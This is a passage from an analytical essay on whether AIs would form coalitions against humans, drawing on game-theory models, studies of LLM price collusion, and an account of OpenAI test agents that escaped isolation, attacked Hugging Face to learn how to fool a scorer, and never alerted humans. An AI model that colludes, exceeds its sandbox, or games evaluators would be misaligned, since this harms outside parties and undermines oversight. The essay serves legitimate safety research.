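An attack here means any attempt to permanently disempower the other side, including retraining an AI or switching it off for good. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though both would prefer peace.

Giving AIs only a right not to be switched off might not help. Humans could still make AIs work for them, so the law would have to leave obedient AIs with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans with more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. Together, those shares come to more than 4,000, which is possible when there is 5,000 to share, but not if an unanswered attack yields 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money, and AIs would know it.

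Salib and Goldstein rely on small contracts to keep the peace between humans and AIs, because if either side broke a contract not to attack, there might be no court left to enforce it. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

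Peace is possible in the model, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium. AIs that expect humans to attack get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. The gains also depend on trade lasting a long time. If each trade is followed by another with probability r, the expected total is 3/(1−r), which is more than 5,000 only if r is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that giving future gains less weight would generally just require more trades, but if r is below that threshold, no number of trades is enough.

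Whether AIs keep trading with humans depends on what is scarce. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at everything, including repairing its own servers. If it is short of chips, it may still hire people to do the repairs, because humans do not run on chips and the AI can use its own for mathematics. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". The AI that Yudkowsky describes wants every bit of the Sun's output, so it would be short of energy, and their argument gives little reason to expect it to keep trading with humans. They intend the argument mainly for AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side.

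The model also treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because the first AGI might discourage investment in others and its copies might share its goals. But their game then assumes an AI bloc, so it can't be used to predict whether one would form. With several AIs, contracts with humans could help prevent a bloc. An AI that got its chips from human suppliers would lose by letting another AI destroy those suppliers. As AIs began to supply each other, it would have less reason to object.

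### Where AIs could draw the line

Hanson's argument works only if robbing humans would make AIs less confident that their own property is safe. They could avoid this by agreeing that the law protects only AIs.

People easily maintain a line like this between themselves and animals. We don't worry that our bank will take our savings because farmers take eggs from hens. One LessWrong commenter doubted that we could respect dogs' property rights even if we wanted to, since nobody could confirm that a dog had agreed to a sale and hadn't been cheated. Humans might be just as easy for a superintelligence to cheat, in which case it could obey the letter of the law and still end up with everything we own.

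Other cases are more encouraging. Salib and Goldstein note that foreigners and foreign companies can usually make contracts and own property in countries where they have no vote. Few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. A legal system can therefore exclude a group from power for a long time without taking its property.

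Robbing one group can also frighten others. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of people it accused, often merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Once the Inquisition imprisoned a merchant, foreign merchants who had lent him money could not get it back, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

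The Inquisition harmed trade in general because its victims owed money to other people, and because lenders couldn't easily tell who would be accused next. AIs wouldn't have the second problem, since they could easily tell humans from AIs. But taking humans' property would still hurt AIs that had lent humans money or owned businesses with them. Humans would be safer if they shared debts and businesses with AIs than if they kept their property in a separate reserve, which the AIs could take without breaking any contract among themselves.

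Much also depends on who the AIs believe has rights. The rule "humans have no rights" is stable for AIs, but the rule "those who can't defend themselves have no rights" is unstable because an AI that fell behind the others might be the next victim. Robbing humans is consistent with both rules, so each AI would have to guess which one the others were following.

Suppose twenty AIs own 99 per cent of everything in equal shares and humans own the other 1 per cent. If the AIs take the humans' share and split it equally, each AI's holdings rise from 4.95 to 5 per cent. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should refuse to take part if taking part raises its chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. If humans had only the sunlight that reaches Earth and the AIs had the rest of the Sun's output, an extra risk of one in two billion would be enough to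 deter it.

The argument from precedent is strongest when humans ask for very little. But if the AIs can verify each other's commitments, they can write the rule about humans into an agreement that protects every AI, and the precedent may then add no risk. As Dai objected, AIs that merge into a single agent don't need property law. Hanson's argument therefore depends on AIs trusting each other enough to trade but not enough to settle permanently who counts as an owner.

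### One AI or many

Many people who hope for an alliance with some of the AIs also hope that there will be several to choose from. In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Humans might survive if the aligned AIs formed a critical mass, or might have some influence as members of a wider coalition, as small states do.

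The main uncertainty is how many aligned AIs are needed for a critical mass. The table continues the earlier example, with twenty AIs that each have an independent 10 per cent chance of caring about humans.

| AIs that must care for humans to survive | Chance that enough of them do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 11 | less than one in a million |

A single AI has a 10 per cent chance of caring about humans. Twenty AIs are safer than one if four or fewer of them have to care for humans to be spared, and more dangerous if five or more do. If sparing humans takes few resources and the AIs bargain, one or two that care might be enough. If the majority decides by force, we would need eleven. If the AIs' values are fully correlated, the chance stays at 10 per cent regardless of how many AIs there are or how many have to care.

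The table leaves out the possibility that one AI might kill everyone despite the others' objections. If each of the twenty had an independent 5 per cent chance of being able and willing to do this, the chance that at least one was would be 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. They think having many AIs is safer only if such wars are rare enough.

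Humans may not get to choose which AI to side with, because the first AI could destroy the second before it can defend itself. In one simple model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second survives only if it has prepared a defence by then. If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI starts 60 days after the first, then the first will be ready to attack 57 days before the second can defend itself. This model assumes that the AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, so it excludes the agreement between AIs that Yudkowsky predicts.

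Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, also concludes that several AIs would be safer. Wu compares the worst case, the best case and one in between:

- If no AI cares about humans, some may still protect us because our extinction would help their rivals more than themselves. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman catches both.
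- If all of them want to help, they can restrain one that has a mistaken idea of what is good for us, such as keeping everyone happy with drugs.
- If only some support us, humans can join them against the rest.

Wu assumes that no AI can destroy or control another, but the AIs could still reach an agreement. In the worst case, AIs that divided our resources equally would have no reason to protect us from each other. In the intermediate case, the AIs that supported us would have to prefer fighting alongside us to accepting a good offer from the other side.

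The AIs might also merge their values, as Dai suggests, which would leave humans facing a single AI again. But this AI would give some weight to whatever each of the originals cared about. If only one of twenty equal partners had cared about humans, the merged AI would care a twentieth as much as that partner did. Even if that partner had given humans only one part in 100 million of its concern, the merged AI would still care enough to leave us the sunlight that reaches Earth, though not the whole Sun.

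## How present AI agents treat one another

Most of the evidence about real AIs so far comes from asking models what they prefer. Researchers have also watched AI agents (language models that take actions as well as answer questions) choose between AI and human writing, compete for customers and work alongside each other. These agents are far from superintelligent, but their behaviour gives some evidence on whether AIs gain by cooperating (premise 1) and can count on each other to do so (premise 2), and on whether humans are unable to join them (premise 3) or not worth having as allies (premise 4).

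### Preferring what an AI wrote

AIs might favour each other without a deal if they felt some kinship as machines. Laurito and colleagues looked for such a bias in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025. They had five LLMs write their own versions of human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five LLMs then chose between the human version and an LLM's version, seeing each pair in both orders.

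The LLMs chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Human judges chose them only 36 per cent of the time, so the LLMs weren't just picking what people would consider better writing.

*AI-AI Bias* warns that AI agents making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general. If AI buyers ignored human sellers, humans would have less to offer AIs, which would support premise 4. But a human seller can avoid this bias by having an LLM write the product description. The LLMs favoured a style of writing, which doesn't show that they preferred AI sellers to human ones.

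*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to check whether each LLM preferred its own writing to that of other LLMs. On products, the LLMs chose their own descriptions 78.8 per cent of the time and other LLMs' descriptions 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three categories, they favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, didn't favour each other's text. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of 2 or 3 points could have been missed.

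So these LLMs preferred text that sounded like an LLM, whichever LLM had written it. Familiarity could explain this. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that LLMs give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever the author is. An older experiment by Tan and colleagues found that LLMs favored their own text by about 15 points when choosing which of two passages to rely on to answer a question. But a passage an LLM wrote also repeats the answer it would give without either passage, so this preference isn't clearly loyalty.

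Papachristou and Yuan showed in 2025 that LLMs building networks prefer to form links with models like themselves, according to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). People have a similar preference, but they still trade with strangers and quarrel with their friends.

### Competitors that keep prices high

Two petrol stations on the same street can both earn more if both charge more, but each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. Their goals conflict, and if they both keep prices high, drivers pay more. Pricing experiments are therefore the closest existing test of Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs with different goals will cooperate at someone else's expense.

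Ordinary pricing software may already do this. Lee cites Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

As Lee describes the experiment in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two GPT-4 agents ran competing firms for 300 rounds. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. They could see past results and leave themselves short notes, but they couldn't communicate with each other. They soon charged more than competing firms normally would, and in their notes they often expressed concern about starting a price war. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

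Both of those agents used the same model, so they may have been able to anticipate each other easily. Lee therefore mixed Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek's model, using the cheapest version of each with its reasoning turned off or down to the minimum. Four agents ran four firms for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated this 20 times for each of 11 combinations of models.

In this market, a unit of the product costs 1 to make. If each firm does the best it can given the others' prices, it charges 1.33 and earns about 0.08 per round. The firms would earn the most as a group by all charging 2.05, which gives each of them 0.20. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns only 0.08.

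Lee measures collusion on a scale where 0 means the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. An average profit of 0.14, for example, would score about 0.5. The table shows the results for the last 50 rounds.

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Collusion score | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
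| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 of 20 |
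| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The four GPT agents have a negative score because they usually let prices rise so high that customers stopped buying. They were bad at colluding, but their customers paid even more than a monopolist would have charged.

Markets with several models scored 0.31 on average and markets with a single model scored 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents from different developers can therefore keep prices high together, and a mixture of Gemini and Claude did so better than either model alone. But the market with one agent from each developer, which is the most like Yudkowsky's case, was almost competitive. Lee considers this drop significant, but it might be chance, because it misses the usual threshold after correcting for the seven mixtures he tested.

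*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, also paired models from different developers. It used an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms sell the same two products and each can make one of them more cheaply. In the earlier experiment, the firms divided the market by each withdrawing from the product that the other made more cheaply. Lee reports that in the 2026 version, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

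### How secure the collusion was

The pricing experiments give some support to premise 2. AIs with conflicting goals cooperated without reading each other's code or exchanging messages. They did so by dealing with each other repeatedly and watching what the others did, as Ruthenis and Christiano would expect.

But Lee's more detailed results suggest that the agents' high prices weren't secure. Human cartels usually last only if members punish a firm that cheats. After the first 30 rounds, a Claude or Gemini agent that was newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. Gemini did the most to keep prices up, and in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which tended to charge a few cents less and take its customers.

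Gemini agents always opened at a price of 3.00. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, all four firms kept that price permanently, although they earned less than half of what they would have made by competing. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but Lee points out that an agent's notes don't necessarily reveal why it acted as it did. These agents seem to have cooperated partly out of habit, and some continued even when it hurt them. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it was giving up profit. It might then bargain with the others for a better price or undercut them, and the experiment doesn't show which it would do.

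The experiments also can't test premises 3 and 4, because customers can only choose whether to buy. They can't offer one firm a long contract in return for breaking with the others, as a large company might do with its suppliers. The outside enforcement in *Institutional AI* worked because the experimenters controlled the market, and humans might not have that power over superintelligences.

### Repeated games between rival models

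In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had LLMs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten simple programs. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The LLMs knew the probability that the game would end after each round and were instructed to maximise their total score. After each phase of a tournament, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

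As in the earlier example of AIs that rely on reputation, cooperating is worthwhile only if another round is more likely than not. Cooperating therefore made sense when the chance of the game ending was 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it was 75 per cent.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
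| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini responded to the incentives, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did not. In the tournament with very short games, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. Gemini was only following its instructions, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call it ruthless. If superintelligences behaved like Gemini, they would cooperate only while they expected to need each other later.

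In another tournament, most of the players were LLMs from three developers, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini cooperated 92.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 95.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 95.8 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini became more cooperative because it realised that its opponents were intelligent. It may also have had less reason to retaliate, since the organisers had left out several of the simple programs that provoke others by defecting.

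This is further evidence for premise 2, although the models were small and are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Premise 1 holds by design, because the payoffs reward mutual cooperation. Nobody outside the game loses when the players cooperate, so even a model that cared about humans would have no reason not to cooperate.

These results are also an uncertain guide to how a given developer's models will behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's model was the most dependable partner for long stretches, and Google's was the one that would exploit others. In Lee's markets, a newer Google model kept prices high at its own expense, while no market that included OpenAI's model settled down reliably. An AI that predicted its rivals' behavior from their developers' earlier models could easily be wrong.

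### Agents that joined forces without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had intended to keep the agents in the test isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and set up joint projects. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

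The agents were trying to pass their tests, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents had found a way to work out the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

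Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| To explore what was there | 44 |
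| Because another agent had assigned it the work | 25 |
| To get its target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These agents easily satisfied premise 1 because they had nothing to fight over. One agent's success didn't make another's less likely, and a trick that fooled the scorer for one of them would probably work for all. Twenty superintelligences that each wanted the universe for a different purpose would find the premise much harder to satisfy.

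The agents also handled the practical side of cooperation fairly well. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and they agreed on ways to reserve shared resources and veto each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Trivedi and colleagues had argued that reputation is of little use to AIs that can't identify each other, and these agents found a partial solution within days. But the arrangements often failed. Agents ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

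### Helping at their own expense

Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Many agents said they were helping their peers or the collective.

Although this looks like the machine solidarity that Bostrom gave us no reason to expect, many of the volunteers had little to lose. They were almost out of time for their task, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated until others persuaded it that its own chances were close to zero. Another backed out of an experiment it had devised itself when it decided that the risk to its own task was greater than the benefit. An agent that helps others only when it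 has nothing to lose isn't a very reliable ally, although some of these agents do seem to have given up a real chance of success.

These agents' willingness to cooperate was also partly a product of training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It found that, in rare cases, agents had learned during training to collaborate through improvised channels even when this tool was switched off, and that training had then reinforced the habit. OpenAI didn't intend to create this coalition, but it had rewarded the behaviour that made it possible. Other developers also have commercial reasons to train agents that work well in teams, so superintelligences might start out with similar habits.

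### Whether any agent objected

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest of the attack. In a third case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the agent that asked obeyed. The group's rules could restrain its members, but they very rarely did so for the benefit of outsiders.

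More than a thousand agents knew that something improper was going on, but none tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it. Some of these decided that it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. This counts against Barnett's argument that plotting is dangerous for AIs because each one that learns of the plan might expose it. Barnett could reply that OpenAI hadn't trained these agents to report each other, and that agents with that training might behave differently.

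The agents' silence is less informative about premises 3 and 4 than it might seem. Humans had very valuable information to offer, since OpenAI's staff could have told the agents that nothing was checking how they got their answers and that they could pass by submitting the ones they already had. Instead, the agents spent days attacking another company to learn about a check that didn't exist. Nobody had given them a convenient way to ask humans, and it hardly occurred to them, so they don't seem to have weighed the pros and cons of humans as allies and rejected them.

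The agents weren't trying to take power from humans either. They often planned how to get past automated security systems, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they meant to hide from people. The agents harmed Hugging Face because it was in their way. Whether the AIs felt hostile would make little difference to the victims of an AI coalition, since Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require hostility.

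### What one developer's agents can show

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They had the same kind of task and much the same training. The incident therefore supports the prediction by Bengio and colleagues that copies of one AI may collude, but it is weak evidence about AIs with different values. We can't learn from it whether the agents would have welcomed a Google agent in the same way, or whether agents with incompatible tasks would have fought over the same resources.

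The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that don't give up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It had also turned off safeguards that its products normally have. When it later repeated the test with the instructions it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If a few paragraphs of instructions can make that much difference, the agents weren't pursuing a firm final goal of their own. One outside investigator was less reassured, and on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last we get.

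The investigation shows how humans can come to depend on AIs to understand what other AIs are doing. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They caught it making mistakes and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. This resembles the situation in item 35 of *AGI Ruin*, where humans ask one AI to check another's work. It also gives premise 3 some support, because people who need an AI to explain an agreement between AIs are in a poor position to negotiate a place in it.

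### An experiment with three sides

None of these experiments or incidents includes every part of the coalition argument. Lee's agents have conflicting goals, but their customers can't bargain. Payne and Alloui-Cros's agents have no third party to exploit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had outsiders to exploit and could talk to each other, but had no conflict among themselves. In every case the agents' immediate goals came from instructions or tests, and we don't know what, if anything, they would want for its own sake.

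A better test would let AIs with conflicting goals choose whether to ally with each other or with a human who has something to offer. Researchers could start with Vinacke and Arkoff's board game, with LLMs from different developers as the two strong players and a person as the weak one. The weak player usually found an ally in the original game, so the person would have a good chance of finding one if the LLMs chose allies as those players did.

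The researchers could test whether the LLMs ally because they are both AIs or because it serves their interests. They could tell the LLMs that the weak player was a human in half the games and an AI in the other half, while keeping the player's behaviour the same. If the two strong LLMs allied more often when they thought the third player was human, this would be evidence of solidarity between AIs. If they did so in 60 per cent of those games and 50 per cent of the others, the researchers would need about 400 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would be a lot of games for human volunteers, though very few for LLMs, so a scripted player could stand in for the person in most of them.

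The next step would be to test premises 2 and 3 by changing who can check whose promises. In some games, each LLM could commit to an agreement by submitting a program that only the other LLM can inspect. In others, the human could inspect the programs too, with or without help from a third AI. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the LLMs should prefer each other mainly when only they can verify the deal. If they still preferred each other when the human could verify it equally well, their choice would need another explanation.

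To test premise 4, the researchers would need to vary what the human can offer, for instance by letting the human control part of the computing time that the LLMs need to play. They could look for a point at which the human becomes too weak to be worth having as an ally, as in the earlier illustration with a cautious AI, and see whether that point changes when the human asks for less.

The hardest part would be giving the LLMs different final values. Instructions are a poor way to do this, since an LLM told to make paperclips may drop that goal as soon as the instructions change. Researchers could instead retrain copies of one model to have different values, much as Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's political preferences, and then check that the differences persist without prompting. They could also repeat the games with each new generation of models. If AIs gained more from dealing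 with each other than with people, and this advantage grew as they became more capable, we would have a better reason to expect the same of superintelligences than any single result gives us today.
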